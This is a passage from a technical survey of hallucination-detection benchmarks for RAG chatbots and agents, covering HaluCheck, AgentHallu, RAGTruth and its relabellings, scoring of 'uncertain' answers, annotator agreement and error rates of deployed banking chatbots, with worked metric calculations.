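| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.00% | 50.10% | 65.80% | 71.83% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.05% | 68.07% | 66.93% | 69.64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.90% | 61.08% | 66.55% | 65.29% |

On the Chinese trajectories, nine of the 14 models scored between 47.8% and 52.2%, the range where guessing would land 95% of the time. Three scored below it. Only Gemini3.1-Pro was clearly useful, and the small Qwen3-8B came second. The Chinese and English trajectories come from different collections, so the gap in scores may be due more to the material than to the language.

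The models mostly erred by flagging clean trajectories. Their average recall was 73% to 84%, depending on the type of error, but their accuracy averaged only 59% over the two languages. If the recall figures also cover both languages, the models must have flagged about 60% of the clean trajectories.

Root-turn accuracy measures whether the detector finds the turn where the error began, which in the flight example is the search for Berlin:

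root-turn accuracy = flagged hallucinated trajectories with the right first turn / all flagged hallucinated trajectories

Root-turn accuracy excludes hallucinated trajectories that the detector misses, so Qwen3-30B-A3B can have the best root-turn accuracy in Chinese even though its detection accuracy is below chance. Suppose one detector flags 900 of 1,000 hallucinated trajectories and identifies the right turn in 450, while another flags 300 and identifies the right turn in 210. The second has higher root-turn accuracy, 70% against 50%, but finds fewer than half as many starting points.

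Multiplying root-turn accuracy by recall gives the share of all hallucinated trajectories in which the detector finds the turn where the error starts. Averaged over models and languages, this share is roughly 0.63 × 0.80, or about 50%. The published breakdown by subtlety seems to use this stricter measure, since its figures (56.0% for obvious errors, 47.2% for moderate and 45.4% for subtle) average 49.5%, far below the 63% root-turn accuracy.

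Locating errors in text was difficult too. On English passages, GPT5.4 scored 71.33% for detection, but its F1 for marking which words were wrong was only 42.88%.

### The first faulty step in real runs

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on errors that nobody had planted. They collected 693 agent runs and counted a run as hallucinated if its final answer was wrong, a wider definition than unfaithfulness. In each of the 443 hallucinated runs, people marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer.

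Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the right step most often, in 41.1% of the runs, compared with 8.7% for random choice. GPT-5 was the best at classifying runs as hallucinated or not, but it identified the right step in only 32.7%. These percentages cover all 443 hallucinated runs, including those the model failed to flag, so the 41.1% is not comparable with the 76.16% that Gemini3.1-Pro scored on HaluCheck's English trajectories. The 50% estimated above is a fairer comparison, but still a loose one, because Liu and colleagues tested older models and had removed the easy cases by discarding every run on which four judge models agreed.

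People also find it hard to locate the faulty step. Before discussion, the annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was faulty. A detector's choice of a step next to the labelled one may therefore be reasonable.

GPT-5's accuracy at finding the hallucinated step rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the run one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered hallucinated. A turn-level detector already works this way. It also used more than three times as many input tokens (25,454 against 7,426), and its F1 for detecting whether a run contained any hallucination fell from 70.2% to 68.5%. GPT-5 did worse on longer runs. Under the ordinary prompt, it found the step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of runs with eleven or more.

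A detector can score well on this kind of task by using position alone. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the label marked the point where they did. In a larger check of 596 failures, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step in only 66.

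Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a detector beats the best such rule. Neither HaluCheck nor AgentHallu includes that comparison, though AgentHallu has its random baseline and leaves out runs of one or two steps. In a trajectory with only two assistant turns, a random guess finds the root half the time, so short runs may have considerably raised some of the root-turn accuracies near 55%.

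### Half a point for "uncertain"

HaluCheck's accuracy metric gives one point for a correct verdict, none for a wrong one and half a point for "uncertain". The counts below are for English text and were calculated from the published scores. Coverage is the share of items for which the detector answers yes or no.

| Detector | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Published accuracy | Coverage | Right when it commits |
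|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Mini | 750 | 139 | 1,111 | 65.28% | 44.45% | 84.4% |
| GPT5.4 | 1,269 | 416 | 315 | 71.33% | 84.25% | 75.3% |
| Gemini3-Flash | 1,622 | 361 | 17 | 81.53% | 99.15% | 81.8% |

GPT5.4's published score is six points higher than GPT5-Mini's. GPT5-Mini is right more often when it gives a definite answer, but it leaves 55.55% of the items undecided, compared with 15.75% for GPT5.4. Gemini3-Flash is almost as reliable as GPT5-Mini when it gives a definite answer, and it does so for nearly every item.

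The published score combines the two quantities:

score = 0.5 + coverage × (accuracy when committed − 0.5)

Qiu and colleagues give half a point for "uncertain" because they consider an admission of doubt better than a wrong guess. But a detector that always answers "uncertain" then gets 0.5, the same as one that guesses at random. A detector also can't raise its average score by answering "uncertain" instead of choosing the more likely label, because with two labels the more likely one is right at least half the time.

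An operator could set the value of "uncertain" from its own costs. If a correct verdict costs nothing, that value is 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). Suppose a wrong verdict costs the bank 20 euros and a human review, which always gives the correct answer, costs 4. "Uncertain" is then worth 0.8 points, and the 2,000 items cost a total of 7,224 euros with GPT5-Mini, 7,288 with Gemini3-Flash and 9,580 with GPT5.4. GPT5-Mini is cheaper than GPT5.4 whenever a review costs less than about 35% as much as an error.

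This doesn't prove that GPT5-Mini is the better judge. It may have given definite verdicts on the easier items, and GPT5.4 might do as well if it answered only the 889 it was surest of. Plotting accuracy against coverage would settle this, but that requires a confidence score for each verdict. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, recommends reporting coverage and this trade-off alongside accuracy. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) similarly does not treat low coverage as a failure unless the error rate at that coverage is also known.

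The half point for "uncertain" distorts recall even more. HaluCheck includes 500 English passages about invented people, places and events, all of them hallucinated. Qwen3-8B's published recall on these is 95.9% and Gemini3.1-Pro's is 53.4%. But Gemini3.1-Pro accepted none of the passages as true: it answered "uncertain" 466 times and flagged the other 34. Qwen3-8B accepted 15. A detector that flagged every passage would have scored 100%.

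Model rankings can also depend on how much credit a test gives for holding back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers tasks on which an agent should not act, and its main score counts silently doing nothing as a failure. Giving such cases half credit barely changed the ranking of 17 models (a rank correlation of 0.958 with the original order), but full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809.

The option to answer "uncertain" helped little on the Chinese trajectories, where it was most needed. Most of the 14 models performed at chance there, but 12 never gave that answer.

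### Whether planted errors can stand in for real ones

Luo and colleagues made a direct comparison in 2024 using their HalluDial collection, which has two parts. In the spontaneous part, five models answered from supplied knowledge without being told to hallucinate, and GPT-4 labelled the replies. In the induced part, GPT-4 wrote hallucinated replies on request. The table uses balanced accuracy because hallucinated replies make up 67% of the induced part but only 24% of the spontaneous part. It also gives recall, calculated from the published scores and these percentages.

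| Detector | Balanced accuracy, spontaneous | Balanced accuracy, induced | Recall, spontaneous | Recall, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.8% | 73.9% | 12% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 81.8% | 45% | 76% |
| HalluJudge | 58.3% | 98.6% | 18% | 98% |

Luo and colleagues trained HalluJudge, a small model, on other items from the same collection. It detected nearly every induced error but fewer than one in five spontaneous ones. Its accuracy on the spontaneous part was 79.4%, while labelling every reply faithful would have scored about 76%.

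Part of the gap probably comes from how the induced set was built. GPT-4 wrote its hallucinated replies, but the faithful ones came from an existing dialogue collection, so a trained detector could do well by recognising GPT-4's style. In the spontaneous part, the same five models wrote both kinds of reply. *PARALLAX* (2026) raises a related objection to several popular benchmarks, where surface differences in the text correlate with the label. GPT-4's own labelling mistakes would also lower every detector's score on the spontaneous part. But style alone does not easily explain why GPT-4o's recall fell from 76% to 45%, because GPT-4o had no training on the collection.

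Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic. They ran their 14 models on collections of natural errors and correlated the results with HaluCheck scores. For accuracy on text, the correlation was 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. That is good evidence that HaluCheck can rank detectors of factual error, but it doesn't show how well they perform. The correlation could be just as high if every model caught far fewer natural errors.

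The agent results are much weaker. Accuracy on HaluCheck's English trajectories correlated at only 0.17 with accuracy on AgentHallu, which is not statistically significant. Recall correlated at 0.87, but a model that flags often will have high recall on both sets whether or not it can tell good runs from bad. Two differences in the data could explain the low accuracy correlation. Thirteen of the 14 models scored within seven points of one another on HaluCheck, so there was little variation to correlate, and AgentHallu counts wrong answers while HaluCheck counts unfaithful turns. Still, an operator choosing a monitor for long conversations has no good reason to rely on the HaluCheck accuracy ranking.

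Training on planted errors also carried over unevenly. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck data, and both improved on its held-out items. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent trajectories. Cho and colleagues' 13-point gap between errors planted by two models suggests that this is partly because each source produces characteristic errors.

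Real runs also tend to contain more than one error. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of the 143 traces in TRAIL, a collection of human-annotated agent runs, had more than one marked error, with an average of four. HaluCheck plants only one error per trajectory, and a root turn is easier to define when all later errors follow from it.

Belikova and Rykov use the term "semi-natural" for a compromise between planting errors and waiting for them. The test maker creates conditions in which a model is likely to go wrong, for example by withholding the passage that contains the answer, and lets the model make its own mistakes. For the bank's chatbot, this would mean removing the loan terms from the index and collecting what it then says about the early-repayment fee. The chatbot would word the errors itself, but the collection would contain far more false acceptances than the live service produces.

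## Spontaneous errors labelled by people

Instead of planting errors, researchers can let models answer normally and have people mark the errors. The wording and frequency of each kind of error then come from the models. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compares the two designs by training a Mistral model as a detector on each of several collections. The detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 wrote hallucinated answers on request, but only 0.663 on TRIVIA+, a new collection of 3,224 answers with spontaneous errors. Its accuracy on TRIVIA+ was 73%, while labelling every answer faithful would have scored about 65%, because about 35% of the answers are hallucinated.

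Spontaneous errors take a lot of work to collect. Types of error that a model seldom makes are also rare in the test, so the results for them depend on a handful of cases. People also have to find the errors, and they miss some and disagree about others. The 18 annotators of TRIVIA+ had two rounds of training, yet a single annotator's label was right only about 77% of the time, probably in part because the sources are long, averaging 9,300 characters. Each answer therefore got two to six votes.

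### RAGTruth and its two scores

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had six models answer everyday questions from three web passages, summarise news articles and describe local businesses from structured data. Two annotators marked each reply independently, and a third reviewed it if their markings differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of whole replies and 78.8% of spans. The annotators found a hallucination in 43% of the replies. The rate was lowest for answers to questions (29%) and highest for business descriptions (69%).

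RAGTruth scores a detector in two ways. The response-level score depends only on whether the detector flagged a reply that contains an error. The span-level score compares the characters the detector marked with those the annotators marked. If the bank's chatbot adds "though branches can waive it for long-standing customers" and the detector marks only the last three words, this counts as a full hit at response level. At span level, the detector has marked 27 of the clause's 56 characters and nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.48 and its F1 0.65.

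The table gives published F1 scores in percent. Most come from a comparison by Kovács, He and colleagues (*Beyond Document Grounding*, 2026), who also trained the last detector listed. The span score for RL4HS, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, comes from *SOPO* (2026).

| Detector | Year | Response-level F1 | Span-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every reply | | 51.8 | |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 2024 | 63.4 | 28.3 |
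| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 2024 | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| RAG-HAT | 2024 | 83.9 | |
| LettuceDetect-large | 2025 | 79.2 | |
| RL4HS-CAPO-14B | 2025 | | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 2026 | 81.8 | 57.4 |

Response-level scores have hardly changed since 2024, and RAG-HAT's is still the highest here. Its training data included both RAGTruth's labels and explanations written by GPT-4-turbo. *TPA* (2025) reports a higher F1, 87.0, but only for replies written by a Mistral model. About 58% of that model's test replies contain hallucinations, so flagging every reply would give an F1 of about 73.

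Small differences in score between detectors may also be due to randomness in training. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a Llama-2-13B detector five times, changing only the random seed. One run failed, and the other four scored between 77.5 and 79.6.

The overall score also hides large differences between tasks. On the business descriptions, GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. The published scores imply that about 64% of those 900 test replies contained hallucinations, so it must have flagged practically every one. Flagging everything would give the same F1 of 78.3. *Hallucination Self-Play* reports that its training method raised F1 on this task from 72.2 to 81.4. If those scores come from the standard test set, the detector started below the score for flagging everything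 and ended about three points above it.

A detector that scores well on RAGTruth may not score well on other datasets. In *RAGognizer* (2026), the large version of LettuceDetect has an AUROC of 91.9% on RAGTruth's questions but between 61% and 77% on three other datasets. MiniCheck-7B scores 63.1% on RAGTruth and 72% to 83% on the others. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's labels, so some of its lead there probably comes from learning what those annotators counted as an error. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found a sharper drop, with detectors that read a model's internal states doing no better than chance on unfamiliar data. It also warns that evaluation problems may have inflated the best RAGTruth results.

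### Errors that the first annotators missed

In a check run for *TPA*, Claude Opus 4.6's labels differed from the human labels on 18% of 450 RAGTruth replies. Either label could be wrong, but two relabelling projects suggest that the original human label often is.

The company Blue Guardrails had two annotators independently review 408 of the answers and summaries. The resulting collection, RAGTruth++, has 865 marked spans, up from 86.

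Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 replies, nearly the whole test set, to make RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first judged every reply, and they kept the original label wherever the model agreed with it. They checked 70 of these labels and found more than 98% correct. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the 1,546 replies where the model disagreed, and settled their differences by discussion. The new version has 1.68 times as many hallucinated replies as the original and 3.1 times as many marked spans. The first annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the replies now labelled as hallucinated.

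Many of the missed errors are small. In one source, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the reply gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". The most common kind, 39% of the new spans, is a generalisation that goes further than the source. Another 18% present an inference as a fact. For example, one source discusses whether a fraternity could sue a magazine, and the reply states that the fraternity cannot show financial harm.

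A missing label turns a correct flag into a false alarm as follows:

1. The bank's chatbot writes that branches can waive the fee, which the loan terms do not mention.
2. The annotators overlook the waiver and label the reply faithful.
3. The detector notices the waiver and flags the reply.
4. The scoring program finds a flag on a "faithful" reply and counts a false alarm, which lowers the detector's precision.

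If someone later labels an error that annotators had missed, a detector's flag on that reply changes from a false alarm to a hit. If the detector had let the reply through, the correct pass becomes a miss. Filling in missing labels can therefore only raise precision, but it lowers recall if the detector overlooked most of those errors.

Mulakkayala and colleagues published all four counts for their best detector, so we can estimate the size of the effect. The right-hand column below adds 676 labels and assumes the detector flagged 100 of those replies.

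| | Original labels | With 676 labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 740 | 840 |
| False alarms | 176 | 76 |
| Misses | 203 | 779 |
| Correct passes | 1,581 | 1,005 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The figure of 100 is a guess, but it cannot be higher than 176, the number of false alarms. Even at 176, recall would be only 0.57. (The two test sets differ by 25 replies, and the relabelling seems to have cleared a few replies as well, so these numbers are approximate.)

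Yu and colleagues scored detectors only on the new labels, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison. The closest available comparison is for LettuceDetect, whose large version has an F1 of 0.792 on the original labels. Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.681 on RAGTruth-Enhance for a version whose size they do not give, with a precision of 0.907 and a recall of 0.545. This is close to the pattern in the table.

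Their own detector, RT4CHART, splits a reply into claims and has a language model check each one, first against sections of the source and then against the whole. It had the best F1 on the new labels, at 0.845 (precision 0.781, recall 0.920). But roughly 59% of the replies now count as hallucinated, so flagging every reply would give an F1 of about 0.74. LettuceDetect and a commercial detector from Vectara (0.724) both score below that. Given its precision and recall, RT4CHART must also have flagged more than a third of the replies that are faithful even by the new labels, so a bank that used it to block replies would block many correct answers.

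The new labels may also favour detectors of this type, because a language model chose which replies to review and the people who settled the labels had built one of the detectors. Labels taken directly from a language model can distort scores badly. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a Claude detector prompted with a few examples had an F1 of 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against labels from a language model, apparently the same Claude model. Human review should have kept the effect much smaller in RAGTruth-Enhance, though a reviewer who sees only disputed cases may still lean towards the model's objection. A separate team found the tenfold increase in RAGTruth++, so it is hard to attribute most of the missing labels to bias.

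### Borderline and harmless additions

Some newly marked spans would not bother a reader. In one case, the plaintiff is "Joe Doe" in the source and "John Doe" in the reply. The reply departs from its source, but a customer-service manager might not want an alert about it.

Niu and colleagues expected disputes over two kinds of label, so they tagged them. Both kinds count as hallucinations by default, but users can decide for themselves. The tag "implicit_true" marks additions that may well be true but are missing from the source, such as the chatbot's remark that early repayment reduces the total interest. The tag "due_to_null" marks cases where a field in the structured data, such as outdoor seating, is empty and the model writes that the restaurant has none.

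TRIVIA+ gives each sentence one of four labels: supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences count as faithful, so annotators can accept some material without claiming that the source supports it.

Whether harmless additions count as hallucinations affects a detector's score even if none of its verdicts change. In an invented example, 30 of 100 replies have serious errors, 10 have only harmless additions and 60 are faithful. The detector flags 24 of the replies with serious errors, 6 of those with harmless additions and 6 of the faithful ones. If harmless additions count as hallucinations, its precision is 0.83 (30/36) and its recall 0.75 (30/40). If they count as faithful, precision falls to 0.67 (24/36) and recall rises to 0.80 (24/30). Two papers that treat harmless additions differently can therefore report different scores for identical output.

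Language models also differ in how readily they mark a reply as containing an error. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three open models judge the 916 replies that their detector had flagged. People had marked an error in 81% of them, while the models marked errors in 91%, 94% and 99%. After the unsupported claims were rewritten automatically, one model still marked errors in 65% of the replies and another in 98%. But all three ranked the repair methods in the same order, so such judges are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how often a chatbot hallucinates.

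Examples may convey a convention better than a definition does. Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a language-model judge that receives a pool of human-annotated hallucinations. Vectara reports that this substantially improved its automatic evaluation. A bank could similarly supply a judge with a few dozen of the bank's own borderline replies, each with a decision from its complaints team.

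### How far annotators agree

Ren and colleagues built AuthenHallu from conversations that people had with 25 models in 2023. The conversations included no retrieved passages, so most of the labels concern truth rather than faithfulness. Of the 251 hallucinated replies, 157 conflict with known facts and 85 with what the user asked. Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. One person labelled the other 200.

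The three annotators had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 31.4% of the replies are hallucinated. Two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on about 57% of the replies (0.314² + 0.686²). A kappa of 0.591 then corresponds to an observed agreement of about 82% (0.57 + 0.591 × 0.43), so two annotators would label nearly one reply in five differently.

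RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.83 by the same formula, yet its annotators missed a large share of the errors. Two annotators who both overlook an error, such as "100 passengers", count as agreeing, so high agreement shows that the task is well defined but not that the labels are complete.

Disagreement between annotators limits how high a detector can reasonably score. When Ren and colleagues scored their annotators against one another, the average F1 was 73.8%. The best of the six open models they tested, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 63.9% against the final labels, compared with 47.8% for flagging everything. The model scored about ten points below the annotators, although a person would probably do somewhat better against the final labels than against one colleague. Majority votes among several models reached at most 62.7%, which suggests that the models tend to make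 the same mistakes.

Human labelling errors seem to lower a detector's measured score less than random ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* replaced 15% of the TRIVIA+ test labels in different ways and scored the same prompted Claude judge against each version. The judge's F1 was 0.694 with the clean labels, 0.609 with random changes, and 0.651 or 0.680 with labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, depending on how those labels were chosen. A likely reason is that people mostly mislabel hard cases, where the detector's verdict is uncertain anyway, while random changes also affect easy ones.

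### One earlier turn as context

AuthenHallu also includes a small test of whether conversation history helps a detector. Ren and colleagues first had each model judge every reply given only the question it answered, then repeated the test with the first exchange shown alongside the second. F1 rose for one model and fell for five. The changes in hits and false alarms below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

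| Detector | F1 without history | F1 with history | Change in hits | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.91 | 64.27 | −10 | −24 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.67 | 60.10 | −7 | −1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.76 | 50.21 | −7 | −6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.57 | 48.05 | +31 | +133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.77 | 48.50 | −10 | −10 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.46 | 36.68 | +3 | +31 |

First replies have no history, so every change comes from the 400 second replies. Because half of each score is the same in both runs, the effect on second replies is larger than the difference in F1.

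Only Qwen-3-32B's F1 improved with history, and its gain of 0.36 points would have almost disappeared if it had caught one fewer hallucination. But it also raised 24 fewer false alarms, and its total of correct verdicts rose by 14. Llama-3.3-70B's hits and false alarms fell by the same number, so it judged as many replies correctly as before. Its F1 still dropped by more than two points, because F1 doesn't count replies correctly judged free of hallucinations.

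Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, flagged 164 more replies when given the first exchange, and 133 of those flags were wrong. It may have been judging the whole conversation, as Jev did when it flagged a reply that withdrew an earlier mistake. Too much text is unlikely to be the cause, since the replies average only 134 tokens. An operator with a detector like this would do better to leave out the history, at least until trying a different prompt.

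These results are weak evidence about longer conversations. History is useful when a reply depends on it, and only nine of the 251 errors conflict with the context. Ren and colleagues also kept only conversations with exactly two exchanges, which excludes those where users continued to ask follow-up questions. In a longer conversation, more replies probably depend on the history, but there is also more history to confuse a weak model. An experiment with one earlier turn cannot show which effect grows faster.

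### Two chatbots with opposite faults

Cho and colleagues checked whether the five kinds of error in K-FinHallu also arise when nobody plants them. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash the questions, history and passages from the 404 faithful items and let them answer freely. The 808 replies were labelled automatically rather than by people. GPT-5-mini compared each one with the original answer and its supporting text, and a keyword search picked out the refusals. This identified 282 hallucinated replies.

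| Type | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 9 | 10 |
| Unverifiable | 4 | 9 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 2 |
| False refusal | 186 | 3 |
| False acceptance | 14 | 44 |
| All errors | 214 | 68 |

Of the 282 errors, 247 are refusal errors. GPT-4o refused too often and Gemini too rarely. If the 404 items consist of 352 answerable and 52 unanswerable questions, as the published accuracies imply, GPT-4o refused 53% of the answerable questions and Gemini answered 44 (85%) of the unanswerable ones.

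The count for GPT-4o may be too high, because a keyword search could count a reply as a refusal when it gives the fee and then adds "I could not find how long processing takes". Content errors may be undercounted, since a judge that compares a reply with a reference answer can miss a small unsupported addition. Neither problem is likely to reverse such a large difference between the models.

The table also shows why Cho and colleagues planted errors for the main test. Only three of the 808 replies were irrelevant. At that rate, someone would have to read about 27,000 replies to find 100 irrelevant ones.

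The mix of errors determines how much a detector can help an operator. If the bank blocks flagged replies, a perfect detector could stop 65 of Gemini's 68 errors but only 28 of GPT-4o's 214, because blocking a false refusal does not get the customer an answer. For GPT-4o, the bank would gain more by changing the prompt so that the chatbot answers more readily.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of correct replies. In its six-label run on K-FinHallu, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 56% of justified refusals and 4% of faithful answers. GPT-4o's 190 correct replies include 38 justified refusals, while Gemini's 336 include 8. At the same rates, GPT-5 would raise false alarms on nearly 15% of GPT-4o's correct replies and under 6% of Gemini's. The detector, its prompt and the questions are the same in both cases, so a bank that replaces the model behind its chatbot has to test its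 detector again.

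## Chatbots in service

Cho and colleagues based K-FinHallu's planted errors partly on the mistakes of a financial RAG chatbot that a partner company had deployed. In an internal field test, assessors read 2,265 of the chatbot's replies and flagged 960 as errors. These included hallucinations, answers that needed trimming, outdated reference documents and poor handling of users' attempts to manipulate the chatbot. Financial experts then inspected 434 of the flagged replies and confirmed 224 of them (51.6%) as hallucinations.

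### How often deployed chatbots hallucinate

Cho and colleagues apply the confirmed share to all 960 flagged replies:

960 × 224 / 434 ≈ 495 hallucinated replies

495 / 2,265 ≈ 21.9%

This assumes that the 434 inspected replies are typical of the 960 flagged replies. If the company chose them at random, the extrapolation could be off by about 1.5 percentage points either way, but Cho and colleagues do not say how it chose them. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 were hallucinated, and 33.1% if all were.

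The estimate also assumes that the 1,305 unflagged replies contain no hallucinations. The assessors may well have missed some, as RAGTruth's first annotators did. If 5% of the unflagged replies contained hallucinations, the overall rate would be 24.8%.

Other operators report lower rates. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes Ryt AI, a banking assistant with more than 50,000 users. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers' questions about a T-Tech referral programme.

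| Service | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Korean financial chatbot | Hallucinated replies, extrapolated from inspected ones | 21.9% |
| Ryt AI | "Cases" in production logs with a hallucination | under 1.5% |
| T-Tech agent, offline test | Text answers that a GPT-5.5 judge flagged | 8.6% |
| T-Tech agent, live | Interactions in which experts found any error of advice | 9.3% |
| T-Tech agent, live | Conversation segments in which experts found a critical error | 0.7% |

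These rates are not comparable. Ryt AI's hallucinations came mainly from the part that answers general questions. If its "cases" also include transactions, where hallucinations were rare, the rate for questions alone is higher than the published figure. T-Tech's first two rates are close, but the offline test used 500 conversations that an older bot had failed to handle, and its judge also counted violations of response rules. The 0.7% is about 5 of 722 segments.

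T-Tech's older bot followed fixed dialogue flows, yet experts found errors in 25.9% of its interactions. An operator that compares a generative chatbot only with a perfect one will therefore overstate how much harm the generative chatbot adds.

### Recall on the errors a service really makes

The field test also shows which errors the Korean chatbot made. The last column of the table below combines GPT-5's two-label results on the errors that GPT-4o and Gemini inserted.

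| Type | Share of planted errors | Share of field-test errors | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 39.1% | 20.1% | 0.842 |
| Unverifiable | 19.3% | 36.6% | 0.692 |
| Irrelevant | 19.1% | 9.4% | 0.623 |
| False refusal | 12.9% | 4.9% | 0.885 |
| False acceptance | 9.7% | 29.0% | 0.821 |

Fabricated details alone account for 73 of the 224 field-test errors. Only 11 contradicted an earlier turn, which fits the low count in AuthenHallu.

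To estimate GPT-5's recall in this service, multiply its recall for each type by that type's share of the field-test errors, then add the results:

0.201 × 0.842 + 0.366 × 0.692 + 0.094 × 0.623 + 0.049 × 0.885 + 0.290 × 0.821 ≈ 0.76

GPT-5's recall barely differs from the benchmark's 0.775 because the changes in the mix of error types nearly cancel out. The live chatbot makes more unsupported additions, which GPT-5 often misses, and fewer contradictions and false refusals, which it usually catches. These changes lower recall, but they are offset by fewer irrelevant replies, the type GPT-5 detects worst, and more false acceptances, which it detects fairly well. Qwen3-32B's recall also stays at about 0.61.

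The result could differ for another service. GPT-4o's errors when it answered K-FinHallu's questions freely were mostly false refusals, and with those errors GPT-5's recall would be 0.87.

Operators can change the mix through their choice of model and training. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) compared three models on 258 banking questions, some of them unanswerable. An untuned Gemma model declined 4.3% of the questions, GPT-4.1 declined 20.2%, and their own fine-tuned Gemma declined 12.0%. They adjusted the refusal rate by varying the share of unanswerable questions in the training data and settled on 22%. Above 26%, the model began to refuse too many answerable questions.

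The wording of errors can matter more than their mix. With the field-test mix, GPT-5's recall would be 0.83 if every error resembled those GPT-4o inserted, and 0.69 if they all resembled Gemini's. Running GPT-5 on the real errors would narrow this range, but the conversations are proprietary and Cho and colleagues cannot release them.

### Courtesies, questions and trivial errors

Real conversations also contain many sentences that no document could support. *HalluDetect* tested detectors on 115 conversations, averaging about seven turns, in which legal experts questioned a chatbot about Indian consumer law. Two of the detectors, LettuceDetect and a small classifier called HHEM 2.1, were designed to check single answers.

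| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flags to read per real error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.306 | 0.969 | 0.465 | 3.3 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.279 | 0.984 | 0.435 | 3.6 |
| HalluDetect, with Llama 3.1 | 0.546 | 0.806 | 0.651 | 1.8 |
| HalluDetect, with GPT-4o mini | 0.543 | 0.943 | 0.689 | 1.8 |

The single-answer detectors missed very little, but about 70% of their flags were wrong. They flagged courtesies, questions to the user and common-sense statements. In one reply about an injury at a tattoo parlour, LettuceDetect flagged an offer to draft a complaint letter and a question about whether the user had evidence.

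HalluDetect uses a language model in several steps:

1. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, so that a claim is less likely to look unsupported just because the search was too narrow.
2. It summarises the earlier conversation.
3. It lists the sentences in the reply that seem to contradict the documents or the summary, or that neither supports.
4. It removes unjustified items from the list, scores the rest from 1 to 5 for severity and drops everything below 4.
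5. It merges the remaining items from all turns and removes duplicates.

In one reply about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the third step picked out the name and location of a state commission, two phone numbers and the closing line "feel free to ask". The severity filter scored the name and location 4, the phone numbers 5 and the closing line 1, so it removed only the closing line.

The filter scores possible harm, not the chance that a sentence is unsupported. A score of 3 covers noticeable errors with limited impact, so the filter can, by design, dismiss a real hallucination. A low alarm rate therefore doesn't prove that the replies are faithful. The prompt also exempts the phone number of India's National Consumer Helpline, which the chatbot is supposed to give out. The published scores are for the whole pipeline, so they don't isolate the filter's effect.

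HalluDetect wrongly flagged an email address in a draft legal notice because it was not in the documents. The user had supplied the address earlier in the chat, and the prompt treats the conversation as a valid source, but the summary may have left the address out. An operator could reduce this risk by passing names, dates and contact details to the detector word for word. HalluDetect also missed a wrong address for an airline office, which appeared in a fluent and plausible sentence.

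The annotators saw HalluDetect's flags and its reasons for them, marked each flag right or wrong, and listed any errors it had missed. People who start from a detector's list are likely to overlook some of the same errors as the detector, which would make its recall look too high. For example, if they confirm 66 errors and add 4 that it missed, its measured recall is 66/70, or 0.94. If another 30 errors went unnoticed, its true recall is 66/100, or 0.66. Precision may also be too high, because reading the detector's reason can lead an annotator to accept a doubtful flag.

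An earlier system, described by Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, used one small classifier to set aside sentences with nothing to verify, such as "we can look into that for you", and a second one to check the rest against the retrieved articles. They used about 50 past conversations from each of four brands with RAG chatbots in production: a bank, a credit union, a broadband provider and a cryptocurrency company.

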